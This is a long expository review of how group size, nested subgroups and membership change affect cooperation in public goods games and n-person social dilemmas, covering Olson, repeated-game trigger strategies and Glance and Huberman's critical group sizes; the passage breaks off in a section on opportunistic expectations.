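# How group size, nested subgroups and changing membership affect cooperation in social dilemmas

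## What is a social dilemma, and what changes when the group grows?

In a social dilemma, each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates than if everybody does. Listeners can enjoy a public radio station without donating to it, and residents of a smoggy town can drive while their neighbours cycle. If everyone does this, the station closes and the air stays foul. Enjoying a common good without contributing to it is called free-riding. Economists, psychologists and political scientists study these dilemmas largely through games that volunteers play for real money, to learn why some groups keep cooperating while others stop.

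Cooperation may depend partly on the make-up of the group. A group's size is the number of people who share the common good and can contribute to it. Its nesting is its division into small units inside larger ones, such as neighbourhoods within a town, so that members may affect those near them more than those far away. Its membership changes as people join, leave, move between units or are excluded. Experiments on size, which looks the easiest of these to study, have had mixed results. *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, by Shank, Kashima and colleagues, lists experiments in which larger groups cooperated more, others in which they cooperated less, and others in which size made no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from what else the experimenters changed when they enlarged the group.

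### The games

Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, a review of the psychological research, wrote the definition as two inequalities. Suppose that m of N players cooperate. Let C(m) be what each cooperator then receives and D(m) what each defector, a player who does not cooperate, receives. The game is a social dilemma if

D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) < C(N).

D(m) > C(m + 1) means that a player earns more by defecting than by joining the cooperators, however many there are. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, and universal defection is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching alone. But D(0) < C(N) means that everyone earns more when all cooperate than when none do.

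Dawes illustrates this with a "give some" game for five people. Each can keep $8 or have the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Each player gets $12 if all five give and $8 if all five keep. But whatever the others do, a player gets $8 more by keeping than by giving, so a lone keeper among four givers gets $20.

Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, prefer a looser definition, under which defection need only be tempting at times. This includes the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and a driver whose opponent will not swerve does best to swerve. The standard games for studying group size meet Dawes's stricter conditions, so the narrower definition is the useful one here.

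The prisoner's dilemma, the best known of these games, has only two players, and Dawes thought it a bad guide to the rest. With two players, all the harm of a defection falls on one person, who knows who did it and can retaliate in the next round. With more players, the harm is spread out, defectors may stay anonymous, and nobody can punish one person by withholding cooperation without also hurting everyone else. Some of what people call a size effect may therefore appear when a group grows from two players to three or four.

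The n-person prisoner's dilemma extends the two-player game to any number of players. In the version used by Barcelo and Capraro (2014) in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, each player either does nothing or pays a cost c to create a larger benefit b, which the other N − 1 players share equally.

In the public goods game, which has become the standard experiment, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. For each player,

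payoff = endowment − own contribution + MPCR × all contributions.

The marginal per capita return (MPCR) is what one player gets back from each token they put in the pot. In a group of n players, the game is a dilemma only if the MPCR lies between 1/n and 1. At 1 or above, a player would lose nothing by contributing. At 1/n or below, the whole group would get no more out of the pot than its members put in. The group multiplier is what the whole group gets back from one token in the pot, which is the MPCR times the number of players.

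This version of the game is linear, meaning that each extra token adds the same amount. Some real goods come in steps instead. A new library, for example, needs a minimum sum, and half of it buys nothing. In commons dilemmas, people decide how much to take from a shared stock instead of how much to give. Shank and colleagues rightly separate these cases from the linear game, because adding people may not have the same effect in each.

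### From four players to forty

With four players, 10 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5, the group multiplier is 2. If all contribute everything, the pot holds 40 tokens and each player gets 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. A lone free-rider keeps 10 and collects half of the other three players' 30 tokens, for a total of 25, while those three get 15 each.

If the group grows to 40, the experimenter can keep the MPCR at 0.5, so that each player still gets half a token back for each token contributed. Alternatively, the experimenter can keep the multiplier at 2, so that the pot still doubles but 40 people divide it.

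| | 4 players | 40 players, same MPCR | 40 players, same multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPCR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Group multiplier | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| All contribute: each gets | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Nobody contributes: each gets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A lone free-rider gets | 25 | 205 | 29.5 |
| A lone contributor gets | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Own loss from contributing one token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Gain to all the others from that token | 1.5 | 19.5 | 1.95 |

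These are very different dilemmas. If the MPCR stays the same, contributing a token costs its owner the same as before but gives the others thirteen times as much in total. If the multiplier stays the same, the owner's loss nearly doubles and the benefit to the others hardly changes. In a group of 40 with an MPCR of 0.5, full contributors do better than if nobody had contributed once there are three of them. With an MPCR of 0.05, it takes 21.

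The multiplier equals the MPCR times n, so when n increases, the multiplier, the MPCR or both must change. Shank and colleagues describe the multiplier as a property of the group and the MPCR as a property of the individual, and show that an experiment can hold one or the other constant as size increases, "but not both". "The effect of group size" therefore has no definite meaning unless we know which one stayed fixed.

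Adjusting the endowments partly avoids this problem. Shank and colleagues report that the economists R. Mark Isaac and James Walker, who ran some of the best-known experiments, did this while keeping the MPCR constant, so that full cooperation paid the same in groups of 4 and 10. In the example, each of the 40 players would get 1 token instead of 10, and full cooperation would again pay each player 20. But if nobody contributed, each player would end up with 1 token, compared with 10 in the small group. Full cooperation would therefore pay 20 times the endowment in the large group, but only twice the endowment in the small one.

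If players care only about their own money, as textbook models assume, the prediction for a game with a known last round is zero contributions at any group size, because contributing loses money in every column of the table. Ledyard (1993) argues in *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, that adding players at a fixed multiplier strengthens the selfish reason to hold back relative to the altruistic reason to give, while adding them at a fixed MPCR strengthens the altruistic reason. Group size can therefore affect contributions only if some players care about something besides their own earnings or make mistakes. Ledyard also reports that raising the MPCR from 0.3 to 0.75 increased contributions in groups of both 4 and 10. So an experiment that lets the MPCR fall as the group grows changes a second factor that affects contributions.

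The n-person prisoner's dilemma has one of these choices built in. Barcelo and Capraro set the cost of cooperating at 10 cents and the benefit at 30 cents. With two players, a cooperator gives the partner the full 30 cents, and with eleven, each of the ten others gets 3 cents. Full cooperation leaves everyone 20 cents better off at either size, just as it pays 20 tokens at either size when the multiplier is fixed. The difference is that a cooperator here gets nothing back from their own payment, and so loses 10 cents however many people play.

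### Goods that run out and goods that do not

Outside the laboratory, how the MPCR and the group multiplier change as a group grows depends largely on the type of good. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A radio programme, the usual example, is worth as much to each listener when 40 tune in as when four do, so the MPCR stays constant and the group multiplier rises with the audience. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. A cash prize that a group must divide is fully rival, so the multiplier stays constant and the MPCR falls in inverse proportion to the number of people. Many goods lie in between. If a tenfold rise in visitors to a park halved each visitor's benefit, an MPCR of 0.5 would fall to 0.25 and a multiplier of 2 would rise to 10.

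Experimenters call it crowding when each member's marginal per capita return (MPCR) from a good falls because more people share it, and a pure numbers effect when the MPCR stays the same and only the group size changes. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) tested for both and found more free-riding in larger groups only when the MPCR fell with size. The argument that larger groups free-ride more, which economists usually credit to Mancur Olson, can therefore hold for goods subject to crowding without holding for others.

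*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) raises the further complication that large groups may tend to face goods with a small return to each contributor, even without crowding. Dawes's example of a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, illustrates this. Breathing clean air does not use it up, but one driver who switches to a bicycle improves it by a negligible amount. The MPCR is tiny because the problem is large compared with anything one person can do. Someone who compared Eugene with a small club that maintains its own tennis court would find that they differ in size, in return and probably in how well people know each other, and could not separate the effects of these differences. Isaac and colleagues make a similar complaint about field studies in general, where researchers control few of the conditions and cannot observe what the good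 is worth to each member.

### Conditional cooperation and the usual decline

People usually contribute more than the textbook prediction of zero. Ledyard describes a session in which four students each have $5 and an experimenter doubles whatever they contribute. Typically the group contributes between $8 and $12 of its $20. Contributions usually fall if the game is repeated over several rounds. In an experiment by the economist James Andreoni, which Ledyard reprints, players in groups of five that stayed together contributed an average of about 24 of their 50 tokens in the first round and about 6 in the tenth. Players whom the computer reshuffled into new groups each round contributed about 25 at first and about 12 at the end.

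One explanation is that players slowly learn that free-riding pays, but this cannot fully explain the pattern, because contributions recovered when Andreoni restarted the game. Another is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if enough others do and stop if others do not. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured this directly with 44 students in Zurich, in groups of four with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Each student filled in a table with how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group had to contribute what their table said, for real money, so a careless answer could lose them money. Half of the students gave more when others gave more. About 30% entered zero on every line. Another 14% raised their contributions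 up to a point and then lowered them again.

Only four of the 44 matched the others exactly. Most conditional cooperators fell somewhat short, and that shortfall is enough to produce a decline. If everyone contributes four fifths of what the others gave in the round before, a group that opens at 10 tokens each goes to 8, then 6.4, and is near 3 by the sixth round, even with no committed free-riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, found support for this mechanism among 140 students who both filled in the table and played ten rounds in reshuffled groups. Contributions fell in all six sessions, and simulations based on the students' answers showed a decline even when every player was an imperfect conditional cooperator. The basic pattern has held up well in replications. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled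 17 of them, with more than 7,000 observations, and found conditional cooperation to be the most common type.

The average decline can hide large differences between groups. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, had 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages play ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five, with up to 12 lempiras a round at stake, roughly a quarter of a day's income. The groups split early into high and low contributors and mostly stayed that way. Groups in which about 60% of members gave more than average in the opening rounds were very likely to finish high. The villagers adjusted their contributions almost one for one to what the others had given in the previous round, with little of the shortfall seen in Zurich. People who match each other fully have no reason to gradually give less, which may be why the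 high-contributing groups kept giving a lot.

Group size can also affect cooperation through conditional cooperation, because what people give depends on what they see and expect others to give. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Beliefs to Explain Group Size and MPCR*, found a similar mix of player types in groups of 3, 9 and 30, and traced most of the differences in contributions between their games to differences in beliefs about what others would give. In the earlier example, where each player has 10 tokens, suppose one player free-rides while the rest contribute everything. In the group of four, each contributor sees the average contribution of the others drop from 10 to about 6.7. In the group of 40, it drops to about 9.7, which a conditional cooperator might not notice.

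## Why would larger groups free-ride more?

There are two main arguments that larger groups should free-ride more. The first is that a member of a large group gets such a small share of what their contribution produces, and makes so little difference to anyone else, that contributing is not worthwhile. The second is that people who deal with each other repeatedly can keep one another cooperating by threatening to stop if others stop, and this threat may work less well in a large group. Each argument depends on assumptions that fit some large groups but not others.

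### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson made the first argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), when many social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would act together to pursue it, in large groups as in small ones. Olson compared such groups to the firms in a competitive market. All the firms would gain from a higher price, but a small firm that cuts its output barely affects the price and loses sales, so each firm keeps producing and the price falls. If the firms then want a tariff, they need a lobby, and they face the same problem. A firm that pays dues bears their whole cost but gets only a tiny part of the benefit, and firms that pay nothing get the tariff too.

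Olson argued that in a large organisation the loss of one member's dues does not noticeably raise the burden on anyone else, so nobody has a reason to react. If he is right, a member need not keep paying for fear that others would also stop and the lobby would collapse.

Olson also gave the argument a simple mathematical form. Let V be the gain to the whole group, C the total cost of the good, and F the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. That member would gain by paying for the good alone if

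F × V > C.

Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1,000 and is worth $10,000 to the group. With four equal members, each gets $2,500 and would come out ahead even after paying the whole cost. With 100 equal members, each gets $100 and none would pay for it alone. The larger group may still get its campaign if the members are unequal. If the campaign were for lower property taxes, someone who owned 15% of the property would gain $1,500, which is more than the campaign costs.

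Even then the group would get too little of the good, because the large owner considers only their own gain when deciding how much to spend, and the others, who benefit from that spending for free, have little reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested it could help explain why large countries seem to bear a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO.

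Olson classified groups by their members' incentives, which depend partly on group size. In a "privileged" group, at least one member would gain enough from the good to provide it alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member would, but the group is small enough for others to notice when someone stops contributing. Members might keep contributing for fear that others would stop too, or they might not, and Olson thought theory could not settle which. In a "latent" group, one person's contribution makes no perceptible difference to anyone. Olson argued that a latent group will not provide its collective good without coercion or "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether each individual contributed. His main example was the state. Despite the power of patriotism, no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary contributions, and all rely on taxes.

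He also argued that larger groups cost more in total to organise, although the cost per member may fall. Someone has to find the members, bargain with them over who pays what, and run the organisation.

Olson's evidence that small groups do better was weaker than his theoretical argument. He cited research by John James, who found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. But the bank may have chosen the size of each committee to suit its task, in which case the difference tells us little about free-riding. The bank's secretary told James that committees should be small when one expects action and larger when one wants to collect points of view.

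### When newcomers do not shrink the share

In the lobbying example, V stayed at $10,000 while the group grew from four members to 100, so each member's share shrank. That assumption is right for a fixed prize. If the good is non-rival, however, each new member adds their own benefit to V. A campaign worth $2,500 to each of four members is then worth $2,500 to each of 100, and V rises to $250,000. F falls from a quarter to a hundredth, but F × V stays at $2,500, so any member would still gain by paying the $1,000 alone.

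The economists Esteban and Ray list half a dozen works objecting that Olson's claim depends on a good that members must divide among themselves. One of the earliest, Chamberlin's *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (1974), separates Olson's conclusion that larger groups fall further short of the ideal amount of a good from his conclusion that they get less of it in absolute terms. A larger group that shares a non-rival good can fall further short and still end up with more of it than a smaller group.

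Suppose each member of a group has $10 to divide between private spending and a shared fund, and their satisfaction equals their private spending multiplied by the fund's total. Each member then does best to give half of the difference between $10 and what the others give in total. In equilibrium, each member of a group of n gives 10/(n + 1) dollars, so each gives less in a larger group.

| | 4 members | 100 members |
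|---|---|---|
| Each member gives | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| Total in the fund | $8.00 | $9.90 |
| Total that would be best for everyone | $20 | $500 |
| Fund as a share of that total | 40% | 2% |

Members of the larger group free-ride much more, as Olson predicted, but their fund is slightly bigger. Here, group size has a large negative effect on contributions per head and a small positive effect on the amount of the good.

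Olson saw part of this. He conceded in a footnote that if a good is so cheap that one member would pay for all of it, and its cost doesn't rise when millions more people join, the large group will still get a little of it. He dismissed the case as trivial in practice because he assumed that the goods large groups want cost far more than any one member would gain from them.

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue that Olson's supposition is often wrong. A good has jointness of supply if it costs the same however many people enjoy it. Lobbying for a tax loophole, for example, may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. Oliver and Marwell accept that Olson is right about goods with no jointness, whose cost rises in proportion to the number of users. But they think few collective goods are of this kind, because it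 is usually easy to keep non-payers from using goods with no jointness.

One example relies on an invented rule that a university department needs one computer terminal for every two members and must open every terminal to everyone. A member who buys a $500 terminal improves their own access by a tenth in a department of 10 and by a hundredth in a department of 100. The purchase is worthwhile only if the member values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or $50,000 in the large one.

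Oliver and Marwell contrast this with the fee for joining BITNET, an early international computer network. The fee is the same for every computer centre, and in their example a single user has to pay all of it. Suppose one user in 100 is keen enough and well funded enough to do so. The chance that a centre with n users has at least one such user is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 users, 63% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000. Larger groups do better here because they are more likely to include someone willing and able to pay the whole fee.

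Oliver and Marwell call the people who provide a good for everyone else the critical mass, and show that a larger group may need fewer of them. Suppose the users of a computer centre want a $125 software package. If each would give $5, it takes 25 of them, whatever the size of the centre. If the amounts they would give vary around an average of $5, with a standard deviation of $1, the most generous 20 of 100 users can cover the cost. With 1,000 users it takes 17, and with 10,000 it takes 16, because larger groups include more people who would give far more than the average.

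This example leaves out the work of finding and coordinating the contributors, which was part of Olson's argument. Sixteen generous people among 10,000 may be harder to bring together than 20 among 100. Oliver and Marwell also accept that size makes no difference if a good costs so much that nobody can or will pay for it. If the cost rises with the number of users but less than in proportion, larger groups do better when a few members have much more interest or money than the rest.

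They support their argument with research on unrest in the 1960s, which found that riots were more likely in American cities with larger Black populations and that campus protests were more likely at universities with more students. But these studies counted events, and a large population can supply the minimum number of people a protest needs even if nearly everyone stays home. The findings are therefore compatible with widespread free-riding.

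### Repeated play when everyone sees everything

Olson could not say what an intermediate group would do because its members react to one another. The theory of repeated games deals with such reactions. Suppose the same n people play round after round, with no known last round. In each round, a member can pay c to produce a benefit b, which all n members share equally, including the one who paid. Everyone sees what everyone else did. They all follow a rule called a grim trigger, which is to contribute until someone defects and then never contribute again.

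How well this works depends on how patient the players are. The discount factor δ measures patience as the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. δ can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

A player who always contributes gets b − c in every round, which is worth

(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

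A player who defects gets b/n from each of the other n − 1 contributions, or b − b/n in all, and then nothing in any later round. Contributing is at least as good as defecting if

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b − b/n,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (c − b/n)/(b − b/n).

The numerator is what a player saves by defecting once. The denominator is the benefit the player gets each round from everyone else's contributions, which the player would lose if the group collapsed.

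With b = 2.5 and c = 1, the group multiplier is 2.5 at every size. To sustain cooperation, the discount factor must then be at least 0.20 for four players, 0.33 for 10 and 0.39 for 100. As the group grows, this minimum approaches c/b = 0.4 but never exceeds it. Players who value the next round at least half as much as this one can therefore sustain cooperation in a group of any size. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) report in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* that Pecorino showed in 1999 that cooperation can survive under perfect monitoring even in an infinitely large group.

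Assuming a constant multiplier is less favourable to large groups than assuming a constant MPCR. If the MPCR stays at 0.625, its value in the four-player game, the multiplier grows with the group and the required discount factor falls from 0.20 for four players to 0.006 for 100. A defector in the larger group saves the same amount but loses the benefit of 99 other people's contributions instead of three.

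### What mistakes do to large groups

In a group of 100, the grim trigger depends on 99 people giving up a profitable arrangement because of one defection. In practice people forget, misunderstand the rules or run short of money. Suppose that players who intend to contribute fail to do so 1% of the time, and that the others cannot tell a slip from a deliberate defection. The chance that nobody slips in a round is 0.99ⁿ for a group of n players, which is 0.96 for four players and 0.37 for 100. On average, the first slip comes in about the 25th round with four players and in the first or second round with 100.

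A group of 100 has a 63% chance of including a player who slips, just as it has a 63% chance of including a BITNET user who will pay the whole fee. Larger groups are therefore more likely to succeed when one contributor is enough, but less likely to when cooperation depends on everyone.

Mistakes also mean that players must be more patient. Cooperation now continues from one round to the next only with probability 0.99ⁿ, so δ × 0.99ⁿ must be at least (c − b/n)/(b − b/n). For four players, the required discount factor rises only from 0.20 to 0.21. For 100 players, it would be 1.08, above the maximum possible value of 1. In this example, no group of more than 92 can sustain cooperation with a grim trigger, however patient its members are. Natalie Glance and Bernardo Huberman instead derived a critical group size from members' expectations about one another.

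A large group could be more forgiving and stop cooperating only if more than a certain number of members defect in the same round. This prevents most accidental collapses, but it also makes free-riding safer. If a group of 100 tolerates three defections per round, a deliberate defector causes a collapse only when exactly three others defect by accident in the same round.

| | 4 players, no defections tolerated | 100 players, none tolerated | 100 players, 1 tolerated | 100 players, 3 tolerated |
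|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that slips alone end cooperation in a given round | 4% | 63% | 26% | 2% |
| Chance that one extra, deliberate defection tips the group into collapse | 97% | 37% | 37% | 6% |
| Discount factor needed | 0.21 | impossible | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Forgiveness therefore makes cooperation possible among 100 players, but only if they are much more patient than four players need to be. Among 1,000 players, the least demanding rule tolerates 16 defections per round and still requires a discount factor of about 0.995. If the discount factor is the chance of another round, the game must last about 200 rounds on average. So group size matters a great deal once people make mistakes, though it hardly matters otherwise.

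The other weakness of the grim trigger, and of any milder rule that works by withholding contributions, is that it harms the whole group and not just the defector, as Dawes saw in games with more than two players. In the group of four, one withheld contribution lowers the defector's payoff by 0.625, which is more than the 0.375 gained by defecting. In the group of 100, the defector gains 0.975 and each withheld contribution takes away only 0.025. It therefore takes 39 people to cancel the gain, and their withholding also lowers the payoff of each of the 60 remaining contributors by 0.975. Conditional cooperators among those 60 may mistake the drop for free-riding and start to withhold as well. A fine on the defector alone would avoid this, which is one reason many experimenters let players punish individuals.

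In *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, Bendor and Mookherjee (1987) found that reciprocity could sustain cooperation in an n-person repeated prisoner's dilemma if all the players perfectly observed how individual choices affected the group's payoffs. Reciprocity quickly lost its value once these observations became uncertain. Rewards and penalties from a central authority then became relatively more useful, and reciprocity worked better inside the subunits of a hierarchy. A later comment, *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, corrected a mathematical error in their treatment of central control and concluded that the case for it is stronger than they had thought.

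However, imperfect observation does not always favour the smallest groups. In Wang and Zudenkova's model, one contribution per round is enough to supply everyone, but each member can contribute only some of the time. Their example is a file-sharing network in which one user or another happens to have a rare file. Members see only whether somebody shared a file, and if nobody did, they all stop sharing for a while.

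Someone who has the file but doesn't share it therefore triggers a breakdown only if nobody else has it. This is less likely in a larger group, so the temptation to free-ride is stronger. But members also depend on one another in rounds when they have no file to share, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who can help. Members of a larger group therefore have more to lose if it breaks down.

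Suppose that each member has the file 20% of the time, that sharing it costs 0.3 and gives each member without it a benefit of 1, and that one failure ends cooperation forever. Under Wang and Zudenkova's condition, groups of two or three cannot sustain sharing at all. Larger groups need a discount factor of at least 0.87 with four members, 0.79 with six, 0.85 with 10 and 0.98 with 20, so cooperation is easiest to sustain in groups of about six. This pattern appears only for some costs. If the cost is low enough and members have the file often enough, cooperation gets harder to sustain with every increase in size. If the cost is too high, no group size can sustain it.

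### Can reciprocity spread in a large group?

The calculations so far assume that everyone already follows a cooperative rule. Evolutionary theorists ask how such a rule could spread among people who do not follow it. In their models, strategies that earn more become more common from one generation to the next.

In 1988 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied reciprocators who contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if enough others contributed in the previous round. They found, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise it, that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about 10 unless the members are very closely related.

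Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups partly because reciprocators are less likely to end up together. Suppose that they make up 10% of a population, that groups form at random, and that reciprocators keep contributing only if everyone else does. A reciprocator in a group of four has a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other three are all reciprocators. In a group of 10, the chance is 1 in a billion. Almost every reciprocator therefore contributes in the first round but never benefits from lasting cooperation. Reciprocators who tolerate some defectors find suitable groups more often, but a defector in such a group can benefit round after round without contributing. Relatedness helps because relatives often inherit the same strategy, so reciprocators meet more often than they would by chance.

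Later theorists have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* models a population divided on two levels, as hunter-gatherer societies are. Contingent cooperation can evolve under wider conditions in this model than in earlier ones, but only if social groups are small and relatedness within an ethnolinguistic group is near the top of the estimated range. *When is bigger better?* (Powers and Lehmann, 2016) reviews the theoretical literature and concludes that reciprocity alone cannot sustain cooperation in very large groups.

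Most of these models include only a few kinds of player. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, simulated a wider mixture based on the types found in experiments. They ran a population of 250 groups for 50,000 generations at each group size from 3 to 16. All the players began as unconditional defectors, and random mutation introduced three other strategies. Unconditional cooperators always contribute in full, and conditional cooperators match the average contribution of the others. Hump-shaped players, like some of the Zurich students, match the others until the average reaches about half the full amount, then contribute less as it rises further.

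The results depended on how the amount of the good rose with contributions. When most of the good was produced in one jump, once the group had contributed about half of the maximum, conditional cooperators made up 96% of the population in groups of four, and cooperation was high. In groups of 12, hump-shaped players made up 56% and unconditional cooperators 23%, and players contributed about 56% of the maximum. In groups of 16, defectors were the largest type, at 49%, and the cooperation rate was about 5%. Cooperation fell even though full cooperation paid each player more in the larger groups.

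Hump-shaped players free-ride on generous groups, but they also helped cooperation survive in larger groups. When Otsubo and colleagues included them, cooperation survived in groups of up to about 13, whereas without them defectors took over in groups of nine or more. A group made up entirely of hump-shaped players never contributes quite enough to produce the good, but adding one unconditional cooperator always takes it over the threshold. That cooperator can get back more than they contribute, much like the largest member of Olson's privileged group. The largest group size at which cooperation survived therefore depended on a type of player that makes up only about a tenth of participants in experiments.

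## Is there a size beyond which cooperation collapses?

In the repeated games above, a grim trigger could sustain cooperation in a group of 100 as long as nobody made mistakes. Natalie Glance and Bernardo Huberman reached a different conclusion in *The outbreak of cooperation* (1993) and later papers. In their model, groups above a critical size lose cooperation even if nobody makes a mistake, because members of large groups expect to have too little influence on one another. The basic version has no subgroups, so every member affects all the others equally. Some later versions replace the number of members with a "rescaled size", which counts each distant member as less than one. Others let people move between units, as in Glance and Huberman's *Organizational Fluidity and Sustainable Cooperation*.

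### When a member cooperates

In *Diversity and Collective Action*, Huberman and Glance (1993) start from the same dilemma as the repeated games above, with a cost c and a benefit b that n members share equally. Members reconsider their choices at random moments, on average α times per unit of time (the re-evaluation rate).

Members cannot see who contributed. Each uses their own payoff to make a noisy estimate of f, the fraction of the group that cooperated. Members carry out their intended choice, whether to contribute or defect, with probability p, and otherwise do the opposite by accident.

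The horizon H describes how far ahead members look. A payoff that arrives t units of time from now is worth e^(−t/H) times as much as the same payoff today. A horizon of 50 corresponds to a discount factor of 0.98 per unit of time.

Contributing loses money at once, so members need some other reason to do it. In this model, they believe that others will imitate them. Choosing to cooperate instead of defecting immediately changes the cooperating fraction by 1/n, and the member expects this difference to grow towards 1 as others follow:

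expected difference after time t = 1 − (1 − 1/n) × e^(−αft/n).

The difference grows faster when more people already cooperate and more slowly when the group is large. In a fully cooperating group with α = 1, the formula implies that a member at first expects to sway about one more person per time step, whatever the group's size. That person is 10% of a group of 10 and 1% of a group of 100.

Multiplying the expected difference by b, subtracting c and adding up the discounted results over the future gives

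expected gain from cooperating = H(b − c) − Hb(n − 1)/(n + Hαf).

The first term is what the member would gain if everyone followed immediately, and the second is the loss because they follow slowly. The gain is positive when

f > (nc − b)/(Hα(b − c)).

The members are therefore conditional cooperators. They contribute if they believe the fraction of members cooperating exceeds a threshold, which rises with group size.

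### Two critical sizes

Suppose that H = 50, α = 1, b = 2.5 and c = 1. The threshold is then (n − 2.5)/75.

| Group size | Fraction that must appear to cooperate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | One cooperator is enough to win over the rest |
| 10 | 10% | One cooperator is only just enough |
| 20 | 23% | Either state can last, but cooperation is the more stable |
| 40 | 50% | The two states are equally stable |
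| 60 | 77% | Either state can last, but defection is the more stable |
| 77 | 99% | Cooperation survives only if everyone cooperates |
| 78 | 101% | Cooperation is impossible |

Cooperation becomes impossible when the threshold passes 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for n gives the upper critical size,

n* = Hα(b/c − 1) + b/c,

which is 77.5 here, so the largest group that can sustain cooperation has 77 members. At the lower critical size, the threshold equals 1/n, the fraction that a single cooperator represents. Solving n(nc − b) = Hα(b − c) gives

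n_min = [b + √(b² + 4Hαc(b − c))]/2c,

which is 10. At or below this size, one cooperator is enough to bring in everyone else, so cooperation is the only lasting outcome. Somebody does have to start, perhaps by mistake, because members who see no cooperation at all will not contribute. Doubling the horizon to 100 nearly doubles the upper size, to 152, but raises the lower one only to 13.

With the same costs and benefits, the grim trigger needed a discount factor of only 0.39 for 100 players, because everyone stops contributing in the round after a defection. Here, by contrast, members expect imitation to spread over a time roughly proportional to n, so in a group of 100 most of it would come after their horizon of 50. If they expected it to spread equally fast in every group, without the division by n in the exponent, the threshold would be (c − b/n)/(Hα(b − c)). In the example this never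 exceeds 1/75, and there is no upper critical size.

The result also depends on the kind of good. Huberman and Glance restrict the model to goods that members must divide, so b stays constant as the group grows. For a non-rival good, b would grow with n. If each member's return from a contribution stayed at 0.625, the threshold would fall from 2% in a group of four to 1.2% in a group of 100, even with the same belief about slow imitation, and there would again be no upper limit on group size. The critical size therefore supports Olson's pessimism about large groups only for goods that must be divided, to which his argument best applies.

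### Long waits and sudden switches

In groups of between 10 and 77 members, both cooperation and defection sustain themselves, because members have reason to cooperate when enough others do and to defect otherwise. Without noise, a group would stay in whichever state it started near. Noise eventually moves it from the less stable state, which Huberman and Glance call metastable, to the more stable one. Cooperation is the more stable state below 40 members, where the threshold is under one half, and defection is more stable above 40.

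They picture the two states as valleys with a ridge between them. To cross the ridge, enough members must misjudge the situation at about the same time, before those who erred first reconsider and return. More people have to err together in a larger group, so the average wait is roughly

constant × e^(nh/σ),

where h is the height of the ridge and σ measures the noise. The wait thus grows exponentially with n, although h also changes with the size of the group, which makes exact predictions hard.

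The switch itself is fast. Once the group has passed the tipping point, nearly every member who reconsiders has good reason to change sides, so the switch lasts only until everyone has reconsidered. If members reconsider once per time step on average, the last member does so after about 3 steps in a group of 12 and about 7.5 steps in a group of 1,000.

In one simulation, two cooperating groups of six merged. Members had a horizon of 9.5, and 7% of their attempts to contribute failed. Going from six people to 12 raises the threshold from 25% to 67% and makes defection, rather than cooperation, the more stable state. Yet the merged group kept cooperating for almost 4,000 time steps before cooperation suddenly collapsed. In repeated runs, cooperation lasted about 5,000 steps on average, with a range from under 1,000 to over 10,000.

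Cooperation in the merged group took a long time to collapse because members rarely had reason to defect at first. A member has reason to defect after seeing seven or fewer contributions, which happens in fewer than one in 1,000 observations when all 12 are trying to cooperate, but in about 35% once four have defected. Anyone who watched only the first few hundred steps would probably have concluded that 12 people could cooperate indefinitely.

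The time before cooperation collapses is very sensitive to noise. When 9% of attempts failed instead of 7%, cooperation typically collapsed within hundreds of steps. Giving members slightly different thresholds, without changing the average threshold, also shortened the average time to collapse, from 5,000 steps to about 1,300.

Larger differences between members can help cooperation spread. Huberman and Glance simulated 12 members in three subgroups, one inclined to cooperate, one less so and one inclined to defect. The group started out defecting. The most cooperative subgroup switched first, which gave the second enough reason to follow, and then the third. In another simulation, six cooperators joined six defectors. The mixed group stayed divided for a while, then switched entirely to cooperation or entirely to defection, with equal probability.

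### Opportunists and late information

The members described so far believe that they have the most influence when everyone cooperates. Huberman and Glance (1994), in *Beliefs and Cooperation*, call these "bandwagon" expectations and compare them with "opportunistic" ones. Opportunists also think they have little influence when few people cooperate, but they expect a single defection to go unnoticed when nearly everyone cooperates. For example, a listener might not donate to a public radio station because they think it already has enough donations.

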